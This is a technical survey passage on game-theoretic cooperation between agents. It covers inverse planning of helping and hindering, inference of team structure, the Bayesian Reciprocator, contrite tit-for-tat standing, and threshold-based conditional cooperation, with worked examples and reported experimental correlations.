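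Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults short videos of two characters, Small and Large, in a maze with a flower and a tree. Small wanted to reach one of the two objects. Large could push Small and move boulders, and the adults had to decide whether Large wanted the flower, the tree, to help Small, or to hinder Small. In one video, Large walked over both objects, which suggested an interest in either, and then blocked Small's way with one step. People and the inverse planner both treated that step as strong evidence of hindering.

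Ullman and colleagues compared the planner with a statistical model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the characters. Overall, the planner's correlation with people's judgments was 0.83 and the cue model's was 0.77. The gap was wider for telling helping from hindering, where the planner reached 0.73 and the cue model 0.44. The cue model also transferred badly. Its correlation was 0.42 when it was trained on videos without moving boulders and tested on videos with them, and 0.36 when the two sets were swapped. The researchers fitted the cue model's weights directly to people's answers, but they also chose the planner's range of settings to suit the data.

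In one scene, Small was already close to the flower when Large came up from behind, pushed Small one step nearer and left for the tree. People took this as help, but the planner did not classify it that way, because Small would almost certainly have reached the flower alone and a helper could have saved itself the effort. An agent using this model would therefore miss some friendly gestures.

### One planner for the pair and one for the player

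Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2016) use inverse planning to infer whether a partner in their grid games intends to cooperate or compete. They model each intention with its own planner.

The cooperative planner imagines a group agent that controls both players and maximises

U_G = *w*U₁ + (1 − *w*)U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the players' rewards and *w* is the weight on the first player's. With one agent in control, the game becomes an ordinary planning problem whose actions are pairs of moves:

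Q_G(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) [U_G + γ max Q_G(*s*′, *a*₁′, *a*₂′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states *s*′, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The group agent chooses each pair of moves with a probability proportional to exp(βQ_G). A real partner controls only its own half of the pair, so the agent adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain the partner's move:

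π₂(*a*₂ | *s*) = Σ π_G(*a*₁, *a*₂ | *s*)

The result is the probability that a cooperative partner makes move *a*₂. Because the group agent spreads its choices over all plans that are about equally good, a partner doesn't look uncooperative just for taking another route, as it would to Grim.

The competitive planner maximises only the partner's own reward. It models its opponent as a simple player who heads for the nearest goal as if nobody else were on the board, and computes the best response. It also chooses moves with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ). Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tried opponents who anticipate others and got similar results.

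Finally, the agent applies Bayes' rule to the intention I and the observed moves D:

P(I | D) ∝ P(D | I) × P(I)

It can then adopt whichever intention it infers, which amounts to playing tit-for-tat with intentions instead of moves.

The model also learns how a particular pair cooperates. In the game where either player can make the detour for the same total, the agent starts with *w* at 0.5 and after each round infers the *w* that best explains what both players did. If Red made the detour last time, the planner expects Red to do so again. This settles who makes the detour, but it also lets a player who insists on the short route shift *w* in its own favour. Where two plans are equally good for both players, such as circling clockwise or counterclockwise, the model raises the Q-value of whatever the pair did before.

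### Three steps in a corridor

This example uses an invented board with the rules and settings of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. A player earns 10 points for reaching a goal, loses 1 point per attempted move and loses nothing for waiting. β is 4 and γ is 0.9. The board is a single row of eleven squares, and the middle square is a goal for both players. Red starts two squares to the left of the middle and Blue two squares to the right. Each player also has its own goal at its end of the row, three squares behind its starting square.

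If both players walk to their own ends, they arrive together and score 7 each. If Red hurries to the middle while Blue walks to its end, Red arrives a turn early and scores 8, while Blue loses 2 points and gets nothing. If both hurry to the middle, one of them gets in at random. The pair earns the highest total, 15, when one player walks to its end and the other heads for the middle but waits a turn, so that they arrive together.

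Blue, the agent, starts out 50% sure that Red is cooperating and walks to its own end. Red steps towards the middle, waits beside it for a turn, and then steps onto it just as Blue reaches its goal.

| Red's move | Probability if cooperating | Probability if competing | Blue's belief that Red is cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps towards the middle | 0.221 | about 1 | 18% |
| Waits | 0.998 | 0.027 | 89% |
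| Steps onto the middle goal | 0.973 | about 1 | 89% |

Red's first step toward the middle makes it look competitive. A competitive Red expects Blue to rush to the middle, so it almost certainly hurries there too. A cooperative Red has other good options, such as letting Blue take the middle or waiting first. Blue's belief that Red is cooperative therefore falls from 50% to 0.221 / (0.221 + 1), or 18%, although Red is following one of the best plans for the pair. If Blue gave up on Red now, it would abandon a partner who was about to wait for it. A Blue that began 90% sure that Red was cooperative would still be 67% sure.

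The second move reverses the judgment. For a competitive Red, stepping onto the goal now is worth 9 points, and doing so next turn is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The probability that it waits is

exp(4 × 8.1) / [exp(4 × 8.1) + exp(4 × 9)] = 0.027

A cooperative Red almost always waits, because if it went in alone, Blue would not get its 10 points. If Red had gone straight in, Blue's belief that Red was cooperative would have dropped to almost zero, but the round would have ended, so Blue could have used this knowledge only in the next round.

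The third move leaves the belief at 89%, even though this move lets both players score. Blue is about to reach its own goal, so a cooperative Red and a competitive Red would both step in. *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines *temptation* as the extra reward a player expects from exploiting a partner who is following the cooperative plan. In the corridor, it is 0.9 points when Red waits and zero on the last move. Without temptation, a competitive player has no reason to leave the cooperative plan, so the agent learns little when its partner follows it.

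How much Blue learns from the wait also depends on how patient it thinks Red is. If γ were 0.99, a competitive Red would lose only 0.09 points by waiting and would do so about 41% of the time. Blue's belief would then rise only to about 39%. The calculation assumes that Blue knows Red's rewards, and that Red isn't competing merely because it distrusts Blue.

### How well does the model predict real pairs?

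Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues matched people online and had each pair play 30 rounds of one of four games. Two were coordination games and two were social dilemmas, and about 50 pairs played each game. For each pair, they compared the share of rounds in which both players reached a goal with the share the model predicted. They also tested versions of the model with only one of its two planners. The table shows the correlations across pairs.

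| Game | Both planners | Competitive planner only | Cooperative planner only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination, circling past each other | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Coordination, second game | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Dilemma, one player walks around | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Dilemma, second game | 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

In the coordination games, a model with one planner did fairly well, because even competing players gain by staying out of each other's way. In the dilemmas, some pairs settled into cooperation and others into competition, and the model could not account for both.

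The full model's figures are less impressive than they look, because the model is given all of a pair's earlier rounds before it predicts the next one. A simple rule could guess the first round and then predict that each round will end like the one before. Over 30 rounds, its predicted number of joint successes would be within one of the true number. If the pairs' success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3, this rule's correlation would be above 0.99. It would get the right total even for a pair that alternated between success and failure, although it would be wrong about nearly every round.

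Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues don't report how well a persistence rule did. The comparison with the one-planner versions shows that a model must adapt to the pair it is watching, but the persistence rule also adapts, without inferring intentions. Two harder tests would be to score predictions round by round and to move a pair to a new board, where repeating old moves is useless. In *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”*, Kleiman-Weiner reports that people still reciprocate when the game changes after every interaction, which is at least what the model would predict.

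An experiment in Kleiman-Weiner's thesis gives better evidence that the planners capture intentions. People watched short sequences of play and rated how cooperative each player was. In a game with a contested middle, they saw a move towards the middle as slightly competitive, but changed their minds if the player then waited. The model's ratings shifted in the same way. Across two games, its ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with people's, though it overrated players' cooperation when they collided in the middle of a crossing.

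### Who is on whose team?

With three or more players, a partner may cooperate with one player in order to compete with another. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, extend the model to these cases with three operations:

1. *Joint planning* treats a set of players as one team and finds the plan that maximises the team's total reward.
2. *Best response* finds the best policy for a single player.
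3. *Replace* takes players whose policies are already known and makes them part of the environment, which leaves a game with fewer players.

An observer can combine these operations to build a hypothesis. For example, to model B and C hunting together while A acts in its own interest, the observer can replace A with a simple policy and plan jointly for B and C, then replace B and C and find A's best response. Each hypothesis gives a probability for every move, so the observer can apply Bayes' rule as before.

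Shum and colleagues tested this with a stag hunt on a grid. Three hunters could each catch a hare for 1 point, or at least two could corner a stag and split 20 points. In nine scenes, 37 people watched the hunters take three steps and, after each step, rated how likely each pair was to be cooperating. The hunters hadn't caught anything by then, so people had to judge from movement alone, and a single step was often enough.

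The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with people's. In one scene, hunters B and C seemed to be closing in on a stag until C turned aside for a hare, and both people's and the model's ratings of a team dropped at once. In another, people identified a team sooner than the model did. The model had started with all team structures equally likely, and giving cooperative ones a higher starting probability brought its ratings closer to people's. Its ratings were also generally more confident than theirs.

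The observer does better when it considers several hypotheses than when it commits to the most likely one. When Shum and colleagues used only the single best-fitting team structure, the correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.86 and the typical error rose from 0.18 to 0.28. In a second experiment, people predicted each hunter's next move. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the team model, compared with 0.38 for a model in which each hunter responds to the others without planning jointly.

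However, the team-rating experiment did not compare inverse planning with a simple rule, such as one based on the visual cues that Ullman and colleagues used. Hunters who work together must converge on a stag, so simply grouping hunters who approach the same animal might have done nearly as well. Shum and colleagues suggest future tests with doors and obstacles, where teammates need not move closer together.

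The calculation also grows quickly with the number of players. Three players can divide into teams in 5 ways, five in 52 and ten in 115,975, before counting how far ahead each player thinks. The operations also cannot represent punishment or dislike, so a hunter who gives up a meal to spoil someone else's hunt fits none of the hypotheses well.

### Beyond small grids

Planning under every hypothesis takes a lot of computation, which recent work tries to reduce. Zhi-Xuan (2025), in *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, models people as planning a little at a time and sometimes making mistakes. The method tracks a sample of possible goals and plans, as Damer and Gini's particle filter tracks attitudes, and updates it after each action. It can handle hundreds of possible goals and runs faster than the person acts. Zhi-Xuan also applies inverse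 planning to social norms. The agent assumes that everyone around it follows the same norms and infers them from behaviour, which takes orders of magnitude less data than learning cooperative behaviour by trial and error.

Another approach avoids planning under each hypothesis by training a neural network to make the inference. *ToMCAT* (2025) uses one part of a network to summarise how a teammate behaved in past episodes and another to follow the current episode. A third part combines their outputs to predict what the teammate will do next. The observer's own profile is also an input, since teammates behave differently with different partners. However, the network has to learn from recorded episodes what a planner could derive from the rules.

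A planner also needs a list of the available actions, which is easy to write for a grid but hard for a kitchen. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose what else two people might have done and to rate each option for effort, satisfaction and social risk. A Bayesian model then does the inference. For example, two people sharing one burrito are probably close, but this is less certain if the food truck had only one left. Like the 2016 model, this one treats the pair as a single "we" that chooses joint actions. Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, it captured people's inferences about what the pair wanted, their surroundings and how intimate they were. The experiments did not test whether people could tell a cooperator from a cheat.

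Helping and hindering are harder to tell apart when players can be mistaken about each other. Shi, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *MuMA-ToM* that if Alice keeps Bob from his goal, she may be hindering him on purpose or trying to help with the wrong idea of what he wants. They built a test of 900 questions about simulated household scenes, and a system that combines a language model with inverse planning. The system beat the leading general-purpose models of the time, though people were nearly perfect. To give each question a clear answer, they state two of three things (what Alice believes about the world, what she thinks Bob wants, and whether she means to help) and ask about the third. An agent facing a real partner would have to infer all three together.

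The agent therefore often has to act while more than one intention is still plausible. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) tests this with simulated vehicles at an intersection, where a robot must infer whether another driver will yield. A robot that planned around its single best guess was overconfident, and sometimes both vehicles entered the intersection at once and had to brake. Planning that weighed each possible intention by its probability was safer. Blue faces the same risk after Red's first step in the corridor, when its best guess, that Red is competing, is wrong.

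## How can a justified refusal be told from selfishness?

A conditional cooperator refuses to help a partner who has defected. The refusal makes defecting less rewarding, but a selfish player would refuse too, so an agent that looks only at the act may mistake a fair partner for a selfish one. Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, simulated an agent that makes this mistake. It estimated how much weight its partner gave the agent's payoff, but didn't consider what the partner might believe about the agent. After 100 varied prisoner's dilemmas against tit-for-tat, it concluded that tit-for-tat was selfish. The agent was selfish and usually defected, so most of what it saw was retaliation.

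If Blue treats Red's justified refusal as cheating and refuses in return, Red has a new reason to refuse, so the refusals tend to continue. To avoid this, Blue has to consider why a fair partner might have refused.

### Standing

The economist Robert Sugden proposed a solution in 1986 for repeated games with labelled moves. FAO's *Co-operation and limited rationality*, a text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, sets out his rules for a player's *standing*:

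1. Both players start in good standing.
2. A player loses its good standing if it defects when the strategy tells it to cooperate.
3. It regains its good standing by cooperating in one later round.

The strategy is to cooperate unless you are in good standing and your partner is not. It is now known as contrite tit-for-tat.

Suppose Blue and Red both follow this strategy, and Blue defects by mistake. In the next round, Red defects and Blue cooperates. Red stays in good standing because its defection followed the strategy, and Blue regains its standing by cooperating. Both cooperate from the third round on. With the usual payoffs, compared with mutual cooperation, Blue gains 2 points from its mistake and loses 3 in the next round, while Red loses 3 and then gains 2.

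Red is still a point short, and Sugden noted that a stricter version could require two or three rounds of reparation. The number is a convention, so both players have to expect the same one. If it is too low, a player gains by cheating deliberately, and if it is too high, a player that has made a mistake may prefer to stay in bad standing and keep defecting.

Robert Boyd proved in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that a modified tit-for-tat can be evolutionarily stable if players sometimes make mistakes. Such a strategy has to be the best reply to itself after every sequence of moves, including sequences that occur only by mistake. Unconditional defection also meets this condition, so the proof shows that cooperation can last but not that it will arise.

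Standing also matters when players judge one another by how they treat third parties. If anyone who refuses to help gets a bad reputation, a player who refuses to help a cheat gets one too, and receives less help until it can redeem itself. *A tale of two defectors* shows that this kind of reputation can't support cooperation once players make errors, but standing can. To judge standing, observers must know the recipient's reputation as well as what the donor did.

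*Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (Sigmund, 2012) describes a search through 256 rules for assigning good and bad reputations. Only eight could support cooperation when the whole population used them, and all eight let a good player refuse to help a bad one without losing its good reputation.

Coins has no labelled moves, but an agent could base standing on the debit. Red would be in bad standing once its balance passed the threshold, and Blue's thefts while punishing Red wouldn't count against Blue. In principle, this would prevent feuds between two approximate Markov tit-for-tat players, in which each counts the other's punishment as theft. But Red can't see the balance Blue keeps. If Blue punishes Red because of an estimation error, Red will see the punishment as an attack, since it knows of no offence.

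### The Bayesian Reciprocator

In 2025, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues introduced an agent that can recognise a justified refusal without a rule about standing. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. Its utility in a game is

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Bᵢⱼ Rⱼ

Here Rᵢ is the agent's own payoff, the sum runs over the other players *j*, and Bᵢⱼ is the agent's belief, from 0 to 1, that player *j* is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. The agent therefore values another player's payoff only to the extent that it believes that player would value the agent's payoff in the same way. If an action lowers the agent's own payoff by *c* and raises one partner's by *b*, the agent takes it when B × *b* is greater than *c*. As the agent becomes surer of its partner, it will give up more of its own payoff to provide the same benefit.

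The main simulations also include selfish players, who value only their own payoff, and altruistic players, who value everyone's payoff equally. Each type chooses the action with the highest utility in the current game, but with probability ε a player accidentally takes a different action. The other players see the action but not the intention.

After each action *a* by player *j* in game *G*, the agent updates its belief about *j*'s type:

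new belief in type ∝ P(*a* | type, *G*, *j*'s beliefs about *i*) × old belief in type

The probability on the right is 1 − ε if *a* is the best action for that type, and the other actions share the remaining ε. The agent can therefore treat a surprising action as an accident or as evidence of a different type, depending on how often accidents happen and how strong the earlier evidence was.

The update includes *j*'s beliefs because a reciprocator's best action depends on them. A reciprocator helps a partner it trusts and refuses one it doesn't, so Blue can't estimate how likely a reciprocating Red was to refuse without knowing how much Red trusted Blue.

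### Beliefs about beliefs

Blue can't see Red's beliefs, which depend on what Red thinks Blue believes. Blue can build a model of Red that contains a model of Blue, and so on, stopping after a fixed number of levels. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation and can make beliefs unstable. With more than two players, the number of models also grows exponentially with the number of levels.

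The agent, Blue, keeps a record of the events that both it and its partner, Red, have observed. It infers what Red thinks of it by working out what an outsider would conclude from those events. It uses the same record to infer what Red thinks Blue thinks, so it never needs to model another level of beliefs.

For example, if Blue refuses to help by accident, Blue knows it meant well. But its intention isn't part of the shared record, so Blue expects Red to think worse of it.

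The agent needs a separate set of beliefs for each group of players that has shared observations. The number of groups grows only in proportion to the number of players if all interactions are private or everyone sees everything. If different players see different events, the number of groups can reach 2ᴺ for N players, or 1,024 for ten.

### Give or keep

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate the update with a game in which players take turns as donor. The donor can give, in which case it loses 1 point and the other player gains 3, or keep, which leaves both scores unchanged. A reciprocator gives if 3B is greater than 1, where B is its probability that the other player is a reciprocator, so B must be more than one-third.

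Each reciprocator starts with a belief of 50% that the other is a reciprocator, 25% that it is selfish and 25% that it is altruistic. The table shows what Blue believes about Red after different moves, calculated here with an error rate of 2.5%.

| Moves so far | Red is a reciprocator | Red is altruistic | Red is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Red gives | 66% | 33% | 1% |
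| Red keeps | 5% | 2% | 93% |
| Blue keeps, then Red gives | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| Blue keeps, then Red keeps | 66% | 1% | 33% |

If Red moves first and keeps, only a selfish Red would have done so on purpose. A reciprocating Red would have given, because its trust in Blue would have been 50%. The weights are therefore 0.5 × 0.025 for a reciprocating Red, 0.25 × 0.025 for an altruistic Red and 0.25 × 0.975 for a selfish Red, which leaves Blue 93% sure that Red is selfish.

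If Blue has already kept, a reciprocating Red is, by the same calculation, only 5% sure that Blue is a reciprocator, so its best action is to keep. A selfish Red would also keep, so Blue can no longer use the refusal to tell these two types apart. But the refusal nearly rules out an altruist, who would have given anyway, so Blue's belief that Red is a reciprocator rises from 50% to 66%.

Suppose that Blue's first move was an accident. Blue's trust in Red, at 66%, is high enough for Blue to give on its next turn. Red has now seen Blue keep once and give once. These moves cancel out, so Red's belief that Blue is a reciprocator returns to 50%, and Red gives. Blue has accepted one refusal and then made a gift, much as it would under contrite tit-for-tat, although its design includes no concept of standing or reparation.

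An agent that ignored Red's beliefs would treat both refusals alike. After its own accident, it would take Red's reply as a sign of selfishness and keep instead of giving on its next turn, which would confirm Red's suspicion. Both would then stop giving unless another accident led them to start again.

The row where Red gives after Blue has kept shows that the model's agent exploits a partner who is too forgiving. Blue concludes that Red is almost certainly altruistic, and because Blue values only the payoffs of fellow reciprocators, it keeps again on its next turn. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a parochial cooperator.

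Blue's reaction to a refusal also depends on its timing and on the error rate. If Red keeps on its first move, Blue stops giving. If Red gives once in a period of mutual giving and then keeps once, Blue's belief only falls back to 50%, and Blue goes on giving. If accidents happened more than a quarter of the time, Blue would still give after a refusal on Red's first move, because it would still be more than one-third sure of Red.

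### The agent in evolutionary simulations

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested whether this way of judging partners would spread in a population. They wrote a program that creates a new game for every interaction. In each game, one player can either do nothing or choose from a set of actions that each give another player more than the donor loses. The amounts gained and lost and the number of options change each time. The actions have no labels, so players can't use tit-for-tat.

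Each population had ten players. At every step, one random player copied another player's type, and players with higher total payoffs were more likely to be copied. One time in a thousand, the player switched to a random type instead. The researchers calculated how common each type would be in the long run.

When players met in private and accidents happened 2.5% of the time, selfish players were the most common type if each pair played one or two games, and the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common if each pair played three or more. Short relationships favour selfishness because the reciprocator is generous to strangers and needs time to earn back what it loses to selfish players. With nine games per pair, the reciprocator did better than selfish players as long as the action-error rate was below about 0.3. At higher error rates, it needed more games per pair to do better, because each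 action reveals less about the player who took it. The reciprocator also did better than a player that tried to keep its total payoff equal to its partner's.

The agent usually recognised selfish partners after a few games. It took longer to tell altruists from other reciprocators, because both begin by giving. In give-or-keep, the two types behave the same until something goes wrong, so a long run of gifts leaves Blue's belief at two to one.

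In another set of simulations, players met each partner only once but could sometimes see how others behaved. The same agent worked without changes, because it updates its beliefs the same way whether it plays or watches. It became the most common type once enough interactions were public. Watching others also helped it recognise altruists, who kept giving to players everyone knew were selfish.

The researchers then used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the agent could face standard strategies. These included tit-for-tat, a generous version of it that forgives some defections, unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, and an extortion strategy designed to score higher than its partner. The agent could also face two strategies that had done well in earlier research. *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move if that move scored well and changes it otherwise. *Forgiver* answers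 a defection with one of its own, then returns to cooperation.

Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, the most successful cooperative strategy was win-stay, lose-shift when both players moved at once, and Forgiver when they took turns. Unconditional defection won in much of the range tested, and cooperation among the standard strategies broke down completely once the error rate passed 0.1. Once the Bayesian Reciprocator was added, it was the most common strategy for nearly all settings in both versions of the game. It still won at error rates of 0.2 to 0.3, and it sustained cooperation in shorter games and with smaller benefits. The results were similar when it competed with every deterministic strategy that remembers only the previous round.

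The comparison favours the Bayesian Reciprocator because its starting beliefs cover every type in the tournament, while the standard strategies get no information about who else is playing. If tit-for-tat is one of the types, for example, the agent predicts its moves by running an internal copy of it. The simulations therefore show that inferring types can help a great deal when the agent knows which types exist, but they are weaker evidence of how it would do against types it doesn't know about.

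### When the players see different things

The shared record works only if the players saw the same events. When every interaction was public and players met each partner only once, the Bayesian Reciprocator could withstand action-error rates above 0.20. But when players sometimes misperceived what others did, selfish players took over once the error rate reached 0.075.

The give-or-keep game helps to explain the difference. Suppose Blue and Red are both reciprocators, and Blue gives but Red sees Blue keep:

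1. Red is now 93% sure that Blue is selfish, so it keeps.
2. Blue remembers giving and assumes that Red saw the gift. A reciprocating Red would have given in return, so Blue becomes 93% sure that Red is selfish, and keeps.
3. Red assumes that Blue regards its refusal as justified. A reciprocating Blue should now have made amends, so Red takes Blue's refusal as further evidence of selfishness, and keeps again.
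4. Blue thinks that its own refusal was justified too, and that Red should have known it.

Each player is now 99.8% sure that the other is selfish. After an accidental refusal, they would have been giving again by now. Both refusals were justified by what the refusing player had seen, but neither player could tell, because the agent's update allows for accidental actions but not for mistaken observations.

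A larger audience makes disagreement more likely. If nine other players watch every action, and each independently misperceives 7.5% of them, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them misperceives a given action. If players instead make errors in their own actions at the same rate, only 7.5% of actions are affected, and everyone still sees the same thing. A player who has misperceived a gift may also refuse to help the giver, and everyone else will then see a good player treated badly for no apparent reason.

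Standing has the same weakness. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, worked through a game between two contrite tit-for-tat players in which one mistakenly sees a defection. That player retaliates, the other regards this as unjustified and retaliates too, and they keep alternating defections. With the usual payoffs, each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

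Missing information can do similar damage to reputations. Sigmund compares two of the eight successful rules, which differ on whether helping a bad player is good or bad. If players see only some of one another's actions, those who consider such help bad eventually hold opinions that are no better than random, while those who consider it good mostly continue to agree.

One remedy is to let a third party settle what happened. In Boyd and Mathew's (2021) model, a player sometimes defects while believing it cooperated. Its partner can then ask an arbitrator to decide. If the arbitrator confirms the defection, the defector loses its good standing; otherwise, the accuser does. Even a wrong verdict lets the players return to cooperation, because both accept it and know who must make amends.

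The arbitrator still has to be correct fairly often, or players would gain by cheating or by ignoring it. When intended acts of cooperation rarely fail and help gives the recipient three times what the helper gives up, the arbitrator must be correct about 75% of the time. If half of those acts fail, it must be correct about 90% of the time.

In Coins, both players see the whole board, so they would rarely disagree about who took a coin. They could still disagree about how much an action was worth, because each estimates this for itself. An arbitrator for such a game would have to judge how much actions were worth as well as what happened.

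### What the model leaves out

The Bayesian Reciprocator has to fit every partner into one of a fixed list of types. In the three-type version, a spiteful partner that accepts a loss to hurt others matches none of the types, and the agent would probably class it as selfish. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that a future version could learn the starting probabilities or discover new types.

The selfish players in the simulations maximise their payoff in the current game and never help now to gain more later. The results therefore don't show how the agent would handle a selfish partner that imitates a reciprocator for as long as doing so benefits it.

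The agent knows every player's payoffs too. To work out which types would give, Blue needs to know that a gift takes 1 point from Red and gives Blue 3.

Finally, each simulated game is a single choice with immediate payoffs and no movement around a board. In Coins, the agent would need inverse planning to work out how likely each type was to take a given step. It would also have to replan whenever beliefs changed, because a reciprocator's utility depends on them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to video games and robots, but they tested it only on abstract choices.

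The agent that Albarracin and colleagues built can represent many more kinds of partner because it estimates four numbers instead of choosing from a list of types. It uses active inference, a framework in which an agent favours actions it expects to bring good outcomes or useful information. One of the numbers is the partner's readiness to reciprocate, so the agent can attribute a partner's defection to its own defection in the previous round. However, the method requires each move to be labelled in advance as cooperation or defection.

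The two agents differ more in how they use their conclusions. The Bayesian Reciprocator stops valuing a partner's payoff when it decides that the partner is selfish, whereas the other agent's concern for its partner is fixed. The other agent therefore cooperated with an unconditional defector and was exploited, even though it predicted the defector's moves almost perfectly. Two agents with the same ability to predict each other, but no concern for each other's payoffs, never cooperated at the same time. Albarracin and colleagues propose, as a next step, an agent whose concern depends on how much it thinks its partner cares. The Bayesian Reciprocator's utility already works in a similar way.

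## What must each method know about the partner's rewards and policies?

To work out why a partner refused to help, the Bayesian Reciprocator needs to know what each action is worth to every player. The other methods also rely on the partner's rewards, though some need them only in training. An agent can't look up a stranger's rewards, so the method's designers have to assume what they are, and they may be wrong.

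The table compares Lerer and Peysakhovich's debit method, Wang and colleagues' cooperation-degree network, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' inverse planner for grid games, the Bayesian Reciprocator, and Peysakhovich and Lerer's consequentialist conditional cooperator. Training means practice before the agent meets its partner. The inverse planner and the Bayesian Reciprocator have no training stage, because they calculate everything from the rules of the game.

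| Method and stage | Partner's reward function | Candidate policies or types | Partner's actions | Simulator | Agent's own rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debit, training | Needed | Learns cooperative and selfish policies | Program controls both players | Needed | Needed |
| Debit, play | Needed | Uses the learned policies | Needed | Needed, unless networks predict the values | Not needed |
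| Cooperation-degree network, training | Needed | Learns cooperative and defecting policies | Program controls both players | Needed | Needed |
| Cooperation-degree network, play | Not needed | Uses the learned policies | Not needed, since it sees the board | Not needed | Not needed |
| Inverse planning, play | Needed | Cooperative and competitive planners | Needed | Needed, as a model of the rules | Needed, to plan for the pair |
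| Bayesian Reciprocator, play | Needed | List of types with starting probabilities | Needed | Not needed, since each game is one choice | Needed, to predict each type's choice |
| Consequentialist, training | Needed | Learns cooperative and selfish policies | Program controls both players | Needed | Needed |
| Consequentialist, play | Not needed | Uses its own two policies | Not needed | Not needed if it has computed its thresholds | Needed, as a running total |

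Every method needs the partner's reward function at some stage. The network and the consequentialist don't need it during play because their cooperative policies were trained on both players' rewards. If the designers assumed the wrong rewards in training, the policies will still reflect that error during play.

### Judging by one's own score

The consequentialist conditional cooperator needs the least information during play. Peysakhovich and Lerer designed it for games in which the agent can't see what its partner does, and tested it in a game called Fishery. Two players stand on opposite sides of a lake, each on a 5 by 5 grid, and neither can see across. Young fish appear on both sides and swim to the other side, where they mature. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so the pair does best if both players let the young fish go. But each player can gain by catching young fish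 as well as mature ones.

Blue can't compute a debit here, because it never sees what Red catches. It does notice how many mature fish arrive, since these add to its own score. The agent turns that score into a judgment as follows:

1. It simulates a batch of games in which both players cooperate, and another in which it cooperates with a selfish partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer used 32 games of each kind.
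2. For each step *t*, it finds a low but still plausible score for itself under mutual cooperation, R_CC. In Fishery this was the score that only the worst 10% of the cooperative games fell below.
3. It also finds its average score at that step against the selfish partner, R_CD.
4. It sets the threshold T*ₜ* = (1 − α)R_CC + αR_CD, where α is a small allowance, 0.05 in Fishery.
5. It plays its cooperative policy while its total is at or above the threshold, and its selfish policy while its total is below.

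For example, if R_CC is 90 points after 200 steps and R_CD is 40, the threshold is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 40, or 87.5. A Blue with 85 points would start catching young fish. The agent can compute all the thresholds before the game starts, so during play it only has to count its own points.

Bad luck will sometimes push Blue's score below the threshold even when Red is cooperating, and Blue will then punish Red by playing selfishly. Selfish play against a cooperating partner usually raises Blue's score, which brings it back over the threshold and ends the punishment. Red can also shorten the punishment by letting Blue have extra points, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

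Two guarantees have been proved for a version that uses average reward per step. If the partner always cooperates, both players' averages approach those of mutual cooperation. If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's average below the threshold in the long run, the partner gets no more than it would from mutual defection. The guarantees are about selfish partners, and don't protect the agent from one willing to lose points to hurt it.

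The proof requires the game to be *reward-ergodic*, meaning that for any pair of policies, each player's average reward settles at the same level wherever the game starts. A lake that the players could empty for good would break this condition. Blue's income would never recover, so Blue might never go back to cooperating, however well Red behaved afterwards. Some lakes might also be poorer than others. For cases where an unknown condition scales both players' rewards equally, Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest judging by the inequality between the players' scores instead, which requires the agent to see its partner's rewards.

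Even in an ergodic game, the averages may take too long to settle. Selfish players could exploit the agent in risky Pong for this reason. In this game, which the researchers give as an example of failure, a player who concedes a point has a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing. After conceding seven times, Blue has a 48% chance of having lost nothing, although its expected loss is 14 points.

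Peysakhovich and Lerer give a second example, in which one player chooses which of two dice will decide how some money is split. The fair die usually produces an even split, and the unfair die usually doesn't. An agent that looks only at its own reward will blame a partner who chose the fair die and was unlucky, and will trust one who chose the unfair die and rolled an even split. An agent that judges the choice of die avoids both mistakes, but it has to see the choice and know each die's odds.

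### When the assumed rewards are wrong

In Wang and colleagues' Apple-Pear game, the apple is worth 1 point to Blue and the pear 0.5, and the values are reversed for Red. Suppose Blue is next to the apple and certain to get it. The pear is three steps from Red, and Blue could fetch it later. Red walks straight to the pear and takes it.

The table compares the game's real values for Red with an invented alternative in which everything is worth one-fifth as much to Red. It leaves out the small penalty for each step. The last row assumes that Blue initially gives a 50% chance that Red is cooperating, and that cooperative and selfish players each make the wrong choice 5% of the time.

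| | Pear is worth 1 to Red | Pear is worth 0.2 to Red |
|---|---|---|
| Red's gain from taking the pear | 1 | 0.2 |
| Blue's loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change in the total | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Cooperative choice for Red | Take the pear | Leave it for Blue |
| Debit | 0 | 0.2 |
| Blue's belief that Red is cooperating | 50% | 5% |

The same walk is the best plan for the pair under one reward function and exploitation under the other. Blue loses 0.5 in both cases, so it can't tell cooperation from exploitation by measuring its own loss instead of Red's gain.

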